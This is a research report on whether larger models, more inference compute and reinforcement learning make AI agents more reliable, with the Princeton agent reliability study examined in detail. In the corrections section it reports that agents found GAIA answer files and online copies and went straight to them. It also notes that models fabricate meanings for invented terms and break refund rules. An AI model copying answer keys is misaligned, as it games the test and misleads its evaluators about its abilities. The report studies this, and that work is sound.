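In a regression on 809 models, Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explained 32% of the differences in MMLU-Pro scores across all the models. Depending on the sample, company-specific factors explained 14–34%, and factors specific to a single model explained 32–47%. Among models from the same period and developer, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. If that held over a 10,000-fold increase, the odds would rise about 24-fold, enough to take a model from 50% accuracy to 96%. But these estimates come from statistical adjustment rather than an experiment, and they cover only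 average scores on one test.

A cleaner design varies one input at a time. Researchers can compare models of different sizes from one developer's model family, or run one finished model with different amounts of inference compute. Comparing models within a family does not always isolate the effect of size. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) cautions that the models it compares within a family also differ in architecture and numerical precision.

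### Do larger models know when not to answer?

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical text editing, with 15 wordings of each kind of question. The researchers classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (a refusal, a hedge or text that does not answer the question).

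Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more right answers, but also more wrong ones because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. The models still made errors on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. Users could not find a level of difficulty at which they could stop checking the answers, except in a few areas, such as GPT-4 on easier science questions.

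Nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models help to separate the effects of size and tuning, since both models in a pair had the same initial training and only one was then tuned to follow instructions. The tuned models avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers, so much of the change came from tuning. Scale contributed as well, because the share of wrong answers also rose with compute among the untuned models. That share rose partly because of how responses were classified. Small untuned models often produce text that does not answer the question, which counts as avoidance, so a model that begins to give intelligible wrong answers looks less reliable even though it has learned something.

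These models date from 2020 to 2023, and the study left out reasoning models and models that use tools. Newer experiments have mixed results. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about more than 60,000 plausible but invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Any answer that treats an invented term or name as real is a fabrication. The table averages their results for two model families over four kinds of question, for both terms and names.

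| Model family | Parameters | Fabricated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 13% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 9% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 18% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 8% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 22% |

Size may not explain the jump at the largest model in each family. The two Llama models come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3. Qwen's developers trained the smaller models partly on the output of larger ones, but trained the 32-billion-parameter model differently. The small Llama model's low rate also makes it look better than it is, because it often declined to answer questions about real things too.

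*AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline a wide range of unanswerable questions, likewise found no improvement with scale.

### Consistency and size

On questions that have answers, larger models usually respond more consistently. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded benchmark questions without changing their meaning and gave them to six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They turned off random sampling, so any change in a model's answer had to come from the wording. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 63% in the smallest model to 94% in the largest. The share of problems that a model got right with some wordings and wrong with others fell from 48% to 16%.

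Consistency therefore improved more slowly than accuracy. Errors on the original wordings fell more than sixfold, while the share of problems with mixed results fell about threefold. The largest model failed on at least one wording of about 16% of problems, more than the 6% a user might expect from its score of 94%. Models with 14 billion parameters had already achieved most of the improvement.

Other kinds of consistency do not follow the same pattern. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often more consistent than larger ones when working as agents. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), models repeatedly identified the structure of the same prompts. The larger model was much less reproducible than the smaller one in one family, slightly but not significantly more reproducible in a second, and no different in a third. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026)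 measured how much token probabilities vary when a computer repeats the same calculation, and found about the same variation in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

The running-total task of Sinha and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that larger models are more reliable. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models almost always got the first step right, so a lack of knowledge did not explain their later errors. Yet larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, with no sign of diminishing returns up to 32 billion parameters.

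Larger models were more reliable at this trivial task, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error when it answered without reasoning first. That corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn.

### Which errors shrink fastest?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether growth in size removes systematic errors faster than random ones. For each question they collected at least 30 answers from the same model and split its error into two parts:

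error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. The "incoherence" measure is variance divided by total error, so it can rise while a model improves. If squared bias falls from 30 to 12 and variance from 10 to 8, total error halves from 40 to 20, but incoherence rises from 25% to 40%.

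In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, total error on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell with size at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, random error made up a smaller share of the total in larger models. On the hardest questions, systematic error (bias) fell faster than random error (variance), so the random share stayed level or grew, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained their own models to imitate a step-by-step mathematical procedure. Larger models got closer to the correct result on average, but a larger share of their remaining error was random.

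The measure of difficulty was how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about each question, which is only a proxy. If the result holds more widely, though, larger models' failures on hard tasks will be difficult to anticipate, because the same request will succeed one day and fail the next.

### Giving one model more compute

Experiments that vary inference compute avoid the problem of unequal training because the model stays the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run some of the largest. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave three Claude Opus models and three GPT-5 models between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. Each model made five separate attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In both, it could keep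 submitting answers, but the feedback was different. One condition gave feedback on whether each answer was right, and the other gave only an acknowledgement.

| Benchmark | Gain from raising the usual budget (points) | Gain from resubmitting, without feedback (points) | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
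| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

The gains in different columns overlap because resubmitting also uses tokens. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little with a larger budget, partly because testers already allow millions of tokens for them. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

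These gains are averages over runs, so extra compute did more than raise the chance that at least one of five runs would succeed. But the averages do not show whether a model solved more tasks on every run or solved each task slightly more often. McFadyen and colleagues did not report the share of tasks solved on all five runs at each budget, although their data would allow it.

Their scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way to identify the correct one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The scoring change made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

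Tests of hacking skills, summarised in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, give better evidence of dependable improvement. Raising one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of tasks it could complete with 80% success from about 40 minutes of human work to about four hours. For the best models, the length rose from roughly two hours to 14. Twenty times the compute let models complete tasks six or seven times as long at a fairly demanding success rate.

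Hacking exercises suit this approach unusually well because finding a hidden piece of text proves that the attempt worked. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing.

### Does longer reasoning make answers more trustworthy?

Models can carry out far more steps when they reason before answering. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn without writing out its reasoning, while the related reasoning model R1 completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. R1 had extra training as well as more time to reason, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of inference compute.

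*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with versions of the same models trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning versions were worse at declining unanswerable questions, given how well they answered ordinary ones. They also wrote at least as much reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

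The cause may be the training rather than the time spent thinking. When Jung and Gonen raised the reasoning setting of one model, gpt-oss-20b, from low to medium, it made up meanings for invented terms less often, 41% of the time instead of 55%. These figures exclude runs in which the model reached its token limit before answering, which happened often at the higher settings.

Hägele and colleagues also found that giving models larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy and, for all models but one, slightly reduced the random share of errors. But when a model happened to reason for longer than usual about a question without being told to, its errors were more random than on its shorter attempts, with little difference in accuracy. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model would answer differently if asked again.

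### Buying reliability with votes and checks

A user can divide the same compute among several short attempts instead of using it all on one long one. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run using the whole budget with ten runs using a tenth each. On Humanity's Last Exam, the single run succeeded 42% of the time, and at least one of the ten short runs succeeded 61% of the time. On FrontierMath the difference was under three percentage points, and for the newest models ten short runs did worse than one long one.

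The 61% is of use only to someone who can tell which run succeeded. Without a checker, the simplest way to combine answers is to average them or take a vote. Hägele and colleagues tested averaging by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With E answers in each average, the error behaved as theory predicts:

error = bias² + variance / E

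If bias² is 10 and variance is 20, averaging four answers cuts the error from 30 to 15, and averaging 32 cuts it to about 10.6. Averaging can't reduce the error below 10 because it doesn't remove bias. It is also impractical for many agents, since actions such as sending a payment can't be repeated and averaged.

A checker can do better, up to a limit set by its own mistakes. Suppose a model is right with probability p on each independent attempt, and a checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, then

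accuracy of accepted answers = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a model answers correctly 60% of the time and a checker accepts 95% of correct answers, about 97% of accepted answers are right when the checker also accepts 5% of wrong answers, and about 83% are right when it accepts 30% of them. More attempts make it more likely that the checker will accept something, but they do not change these percentages. On a task the model always gets wrong, every accepted answer is wrong.

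The feedback in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment amounts to a perfect checker (b = 0). It nearly tripled the gain from resubmitting on Humanity's Last Exam, where models otherwise have little evidence of whether they are right, but made no statistically clear difference on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench. A small pilot suggested that a language model could choose among the submissions well enough to recover much of the benefit on some benchmarks. In ordinary office work, an imperfect judge like this is often the only checker available.

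Extra compute without a checker can make a system less trustworthy. Faghih and colleagues had models write several versions of a factual question before answering it, and reported better performance for six of seven models. But the method changed how often the models answered more than it changed their factual knowledge. For Qwen3 8B, right answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, but wrong answers rose from 48% to 76%, because the model declined far fewer questions. GPT-4o gave fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones.

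### How well does reinforcement learning scale?

Developers can also use more compute for reinforcement learning. Ord estimated in October 2025 that this improves performance much less than the same proportional increase in inference compute. The main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

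On a logarithmic scale, the line for reinforcement learning is half as steep as the line for inference, so matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take 10,000 (100²) times as much reinforcement learning. If both curves kept the S-shape described earlier, going from 80% to 99% accuracy would take about 200 times as much inference compute, or about 40,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

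Early gains nevertheless required little extra compute, because developers started with very little reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that it may have added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. A chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 used as much compute as the initial training. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

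The estimate rests on a few charts that companies released to present their products. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the scale from the axes' spacing. A later chart for o3 fits the same trend, but it comes from the same company and covers the same competition. Other developers keep their training curves confidential.

Critics also questioned whether compute used for reinforcement learning is interchangeable with compute used for reasoning. A model with little reinforcement learning may stop improving no matter how long it reasons, and more training can raise that limit. Ord replied that most of the benefit still comes from making longer reasoning productive, and that users must pay for the longer reasoning every time. Critics also objected that answers grow longer during this training, which uses more compute without teaching the model more.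 Ord accepted that this could explain part of the poor scaling, in which case developers might improve scaling by controlling the length of answers. None of the charts shows how often a model solves the same problem on every attempt.

### The limits of public models

These experiments cover a range of scale much smaller than a ten-thousand-fold increase. The largest Qwen3 model in the rewording test has about 53 times as many parameters as the smallest, and compute would differ by the same factor if all the models were trained on the same amount of text. Among the older models that Zhou and colleagues tested, training compute varies about 315-fold within the BLOOM family and about 490-fold within the original GPT-3 family. If errors fell as the fourth root of compute, a 53-fold increase would cut them by a factor of only 2.7. Differences in tuning between two models could easily hide an effect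 of that size.

Leading developers rarely disclose the size or training compute of their models, and the smaller versions they sell may also differ in data and training. Outsiders can vary the inference budget of these models but not their scale. Most experiments on size therefore use freely available models and test them on short questions with known answers, not the long tasks businesses want agents to do.

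To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would need a family of models with the same data and the same later training, spanning at least a thousandfold range of compute. They would then run each model many times on each of a set of long tasks, including some impossible ones, and record how many tasks it completed in every run and how often it reported that it could not complete a task. No such family was available for any of these studies.

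## Repeated-run tests of reliability across model generations

Running the same task several times shows how much of an agent's score depends on luck. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* does this for 15 commercial models released over about two years. It cannot isolate the effect of scale, because the models also differ in data, training and much else, but it tests the kind of model that businesses buy. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University wanted to know why agents that score well on benchmarks still fail in use, as Replit's and OpenAI's agents and a New York City chatbot had. They first circulated a preprint, then presented a corrected version with newer models at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. In a summary for general readers, they conclude that models have grown far more capable but "only slightly more reliable".

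### What the agents had to do

The study uses two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline tasks of τ-bench. GAIA consists of questions that people find simple but that take several steps to answer, such as searching the web, running code and reading a spreadsheet. People typically get more than 90% right. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 of these questions, at three levels of difficulty. In the airline tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. It succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

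τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, so the study's main results cover only the remaining 26. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench lists the kinds of error, including answer keys that require an agent to cancel flights when the airline's policy forbids it. Such errors make an agent look overconfident as well as inaccurate, because it may solve a task, report high confidence and still lose the point. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an accuracy of 52.8% on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the checked 26. Its predictability score is 0.56 on the full set and 0.78 on the checked one.

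The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested each agent in several ways:

- They ran every task five times with identical instructions.
- They had GPT-4o write five new versions of each instruction, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users.
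- They made tools fail at random, with a 20% chance of a fault on each call. Most faults were timeouts, server errors or refusals because of too many requests.
- They renamed data fields and changed the format of dates and times without changing their meaning.
- They asked the agent, after each task, to rate its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o also read the transcripts and looked for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or refunding the wrong amount.

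### How the scores work

Rabanser and colleagues turn these results into twelve measures, each from 0 to 1. Four of them concern consistency. The most important is outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² described earlier, with p measured as the share of successful runs. Two others compare the agent's actions between runs. One looks at the mix of actions, and the other looks at their order by counting how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one run's list of actions into another's. The fourth measures how steady the cost of a task is:

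resource consistency = exp(−average of standard deviation / mean)

The average covers resources such as money, time and tool calls. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA, which means that the standard deviation of its resource use was about half the mean.

Robustness compares accuracy under a disturbance with normal accuracy:

robustness = min(disturbed accuracy / normal accuracy, 1)

The study calculates this ratio separately for faults, changes in data format and reworded instructions. An agent that normally succeeds 80% of the time, but 60% of the time when instructions are reworded, scores 0.75 for reworded instructions.

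Predictability depends on the agent's stated confidence. Calibration is high if the agent succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure it, the study groups runs by confidence, takes the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, and subtracts that from 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third measure combines the two, using the Brier score, a standard way of grading probability forecasts:

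predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent with 90% confidence loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

Safety has two measures, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule and the average severity of the violations in the rest. Together they give

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity

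A severity of 0.25 is low, 0.5 is medium and 1 is high.

The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a high average.

### Corrections since the preprint

Four readers pointed out a mistake in the preprint's formula for outcome consistency. Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of five. The variance of its results is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The preprint used the formula for estimating a larger population's variance from a small sample, which multiplies this by 5/4 to give 0.20. It then divided by 0.16, which it treated as the largest possible variance at that success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. This gave −0.25, which the formula raised to 0.

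This method scored every task with mixed results 0, whatever the mixture. The final formula gives (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 for four successes in five, and 0.04 for three in five. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the preprint, reported outcome consistency from 30% to 75%. In the final results, the averages over both benchmarks range from 0.55 to 0.87.

The new formula still overstates an agent's underlying consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a true consistency of 0.36, but the formula gives 0.49 on average after five runs and 0.57 after three. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, explains that the group chose to describe the runs it observed rather than estimate what a larger set would show.

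The group also found three ways agents could get at GAIA's answers. A folder that the agents could open contained a file with the correct answer next to the question. The names of attached files revealed that the task came from GAIA. Agents with web access could also find copies of the answers online, and the group saw many cases of agents going straight to them. The group removed the answers from the file, changed the file names and blocked common sites that host the benchmark.

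An agent that copies an answer key looks both accurate and consistent, so these leaks could have distorted the consistency scores as well as the accuracy scores. Other faults had made GAIA harder than it should have been. For example, every task with an Excel spreadsheet had failed because a software component was missing. The corrections could therefore raise or lower GAIA scores, and a difference between a preprint score and a final score need not reflect a difference between models.

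### Results by dimension

The table shows the final results for nine of the models, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
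| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
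| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The newest models were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but not always more reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate than Opus 4.5 but slightly less reliable overall. GPT-5.5 raised OpenAI's score on τ-bench from 0.81 to 0.89. On GAIA, Princeton describes both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 as no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's predecessor here is presumably GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, which the study tested separately, because GPT-5.2 without reasoning scored only 0.72, compared with 0.79 for GPT-5.5.

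Consistency remained low on GAIA for some of the newest models. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8% and an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA, compared with a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench. The airline tasks in τ-bench allow only a few sensible sequences of actions, whereas an agent answering a GAIA question may visit different websites each time. Agents were also better at repeating the same kinds of action than the same order. Averaged over the two benchmarks, their scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the order.

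Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs. In Google's results, Gemini 3.5 Flash had higher outcome consistency than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on τ-bench (0.86 against 0.79) and almost the same on GAIA (0.84 against 0.83), but Flash is also the newer model. When the other consistency measures are included, the Pro models score slightly higher in three of the four comparisons between Pro and Flash, so the evidence from this family is weak.

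**Robustness** to faults and format changes was close to 1 for most agents, though the fault test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and only 20% of calls develop a fault, so the agent sees an error on about 2% of calls.

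Rewording was harder for the models to handle, especially on GAIA. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.77, meaning its accuracy fell from about 69% to 53% when the same questions were reworded to sound like a casual user. Opus 4.7 scored 0.96. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.73, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.91. These are large improvements within half a year, although Rabanser and colleagues describe the latest models' gains as generally modest.

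**Predictability** improved in calibration but not in discrimination. Calibration rose as models became less overconfident, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.97 on GAIA. Opus 4.7 then fell to 0.76 because it was consistently underconfident, the only model in the study with this problem. Discrimination on GAIA also fell, from 0.80 for Opus 4.5 to 0.63 for Opus 4.7, and from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash a year later. On τ-bench, however, it rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5.

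A company that wants to check only the doubtful part of an agent's work needs an agent whose confidence discriminates well between successes and failures. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but the company can't use that confidence to decide which fifth of the work to check.

**Safety** improved the most. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all models. When GPT-5.5 broke a rule, the average severity was 0.6, slightly above medium. On GAIA, nearly every agent followed the rules almost all the time.

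### Consistent failure

Failing a task every time raises outcome consistency as much as succeeding every time does, which makes the older models look better because they failed so often. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists Claude 3 Haiku with an accuracy of 12.9% and an outcome consistency of 0.84. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the same consistency with an accuracy of 79.2%.

The two published figures are enough to work out roughly how often an agent would succeed twice in a row. If A is accuracy and C is outcome consistency, multiplying out (2p − 1)² and averaging over tasks gives

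average of p² = A − (1 − C)/4

This is about 9% for Claude 3 Haiku and about 75% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A customer would notice a large difference between these agents, but their outcome consistency is the same.

The paper specifies five runs per τ-bench task, but the published figures for these models fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks. On Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, an accuracy of 20.5% corresponds to 16 successes in 78 runs, and an outcome consistency of 0.761 corresponds to mixed results on seven tasks. Claude 3 Haiku therefore solved at most three of the 26 tasks on all three runs. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 19 tasks on all three runs, had mixed results on four and always failed the other three, but its outcome consistency was only 0.10 higher than Claude 3 Haiku's.

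Rabanser and colleagues intended to separate consistency from ability. They argue that failures confined to the same tasks are easier to manage, partly because developers can trace them, which is a good reason to report consistency. But when a model goes from failing almost every task to succeeding on most, people may be able to depend on it more than before even if its consistency score stays flat.

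The test was also harder for the newer models. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling where they could, which removes a major source of variation between runs. Reasoning models do not allow this, so they ran with their makers' default settings. Four of the five models from 2024 were not reasoning models, which gave them an advantage in consistency and may make progress since 2024 look slower than it was. Rabanser and colleagues warn that turning off sampling may overstate the reliability that users can achieve in practice.

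### How far predictability depends on accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues write in their essay that they designed the measures so that better accuracy would not automatically raise reliability. The predictability score does not fully meet this aim. If an agent reports 100% confidence on every task, it loses nothing when it succeeds and a full point when it fails, so its predictability equals its accuracy. Its calibration also equals its accuracy.

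Google's models come close to this on τ-bench:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, was 0.57 and 0.52 for the two newest models, little better than chance. Their calibration improved mainly because their success rates rose closer to their confidence levels.

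Even a good predictability score may contain little information about individual tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives a predictability of 0.844. An agent with the same 79.5% accuracy would score 0.837 (1 − 0.795 × 0.205) by reporting 79.5% confidence every time. Opus 4.7 scored 0.73 on GAIA, below the 0.80 it would have got by always reporting its average accuracy.

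A review on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, raised the question of whether the twelve measures were correlated, in which case the overall score might count the same property twice. Among the 15 agents in Princeton's final averages, accuracy correlates at about 0.93 with predictability but only about 0.54 with consistency. The overall reliability score correlates at about 0.92 with accuracy and rises by about 0.026 for every ten points of accuracy.

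Most of the improvement over time came from predictability. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, predictability on τ-bench rose from 0.38 to 0.82, while consistency rose only from 0.74 to 0.78 and robustness fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.97. On GAIA, predictability accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. The dependence on accuracy therefore makes the measured progress in reliability look larger, and a score built only from consistency and robustness would have barely changed on τ-bench. This is partly because those two measures had little room to show progress. Robustness was already near its maximum, and the oldest model's steady failures had raised its consistency score.

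The same review objected that models are known to be poor judges of their own confidence, and that the confidence they report can depend on how they are asked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that other methods need either access to a model's internal calculations, training data for a separate predictor, or a second model to act as judge. Asking the agent is the only practical option for most users of commercial models, so the results show what those users can expect.

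### How small is a small gain?

Between the oldest model and the newest, average accuracy rose by 63 percentage points and the reliability score rose by 0.16. Reliability had much less room to rise, because the oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, started at 0.69 for reliability and 16.7% for accuracy. It is therefore fairer to compare how much of the distance to a perfect score each measure covered.

| Change of model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Share of gap closed | Reliability | Share of gap closed |
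|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 12.9% to 79.2% | 76% | 0.69 to 0.84 | about 50% |
| Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 20.5% to 80.8% | 76% | 0.70 to 0.86 | about 50% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 33.2% to 62.8% | 44% | 0.72 to 0.79 | about 25% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 48% | 0.81 to 0.89 | about 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 50% | 0.78 to 0.82 | about 20% |
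| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 37% | 0.81 to 0.86 | about 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | GAIA | 68.5% to 73.3% | 15% | 0.85 to 0.84 | none |

Reliability lags in every row, so the main finding still holds. But "small" is harder to defend as a description of the whole period, because the newest model closed about half of the gap left by the oldest.

Starting from Claude 3 Haiku exaggerates progress, since it had the lowest reliability of all 15 models. The other 14 scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on GAIA, although their accuracy ranged from 26% to 79%. One answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly but was as reliable, by this measure, as Gemini 3.1 Pro. This supports the description of progress on GAIA as slight, although consistent failure probably raised that model's score too.

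In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues say they expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They therefore do not believe in extending a straight line through the preprint's results, which would reach 100% in about three years. If they are right, progress is better measured by the factor by which the shortfall from 100% shrinks. Over the 26 months between the oldest and newest models, failures became about four times rarer and the shortfall in reliability about halved. At that pace, the reliability score would take more than eight years to rise from 0.85 to 0.99. This forecast rests on only two models, but it shows how much the answer depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

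The result also depends on which dimensions are averaged. Safety improved more than any other dimension on τ-bench, from 0.55 to 0.99 between the same two models, but the overall score excludes it. With safety included at equal weight, reliability on τ-bench would have risen from 0.66 to 0.89 instead of from 0.70 to 0.86. The PREreview article criticised equal weighting in general, since a bank would care much more about broken rules than about variable costs. The final paper keeps equal weights as a default and advises users to choose their own. It also states that the choice of measures is partly subjective, though the group chose them before running the experiments.

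A more basic objection is that separate measures of reliability will become unnecessary once models are accurate enough. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can safely report full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree but consider this irrelevant for now, because leading models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones. They think accuracy on unsupervised, high-stakes work would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for this. They accept that much lower reliability can be enough when a person reviews the work first, as with a coding assistant.

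### What the study can show about scale

The study does not use any measure of compute. It plots reliability against release date and accuracy, and its model tiers, such as "efficient" and "frontier", are not based on size or training compute. Its finding that reliability rose more slowly than accuracy is therefore evidence about progress in general, not about compute in particular.

Princeton goes further and says that the results on model size suggest "scaling alone will not solve the reliability problem". Its evidence is that smaller models tend to be more consistent. But smaller models are also usually less accurate, and low accuracy can itself produce a high consistency score. Isolating the effect of size would require comparing models on tasks where they have similar success rates, or counting the tasks each model solves every time.

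Reasoning models give only a rough indication of how more inference compute affects reliability, because most of the comparisons are between different models with different training. They were generally more reliable than other models, but this advantage was smaller than their advantage in accuracy, and they were not significantly more predictable on GAIA or more consistent on τ-bench.

The tests are also small. With three runs of 26 tasks, a single task that changes from uniform to mixed results lowers outcome consistency by 0.034. That equals the difference between GPT-5.5's 0.829 and the 0.795 on Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. GAIA has more tasks, but neither benchmark covers work that lasts for days or requires specialist knowledge. The tests used only one agent design per benchmark, and the group plans to repeat them with commercial agents such as Claude Code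 and OpenAI's Codex. The safety scores rely on GPT-4o as the judge, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it may make mistakes.

Their appendix lists whether reliability emerges with scale as an open research question. They take their results to suggest that scaling is not enough, but write that separating the causes will require studies that control for model size, training data and agent design.

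## Stricter thresholds: repeated success and longer tasks

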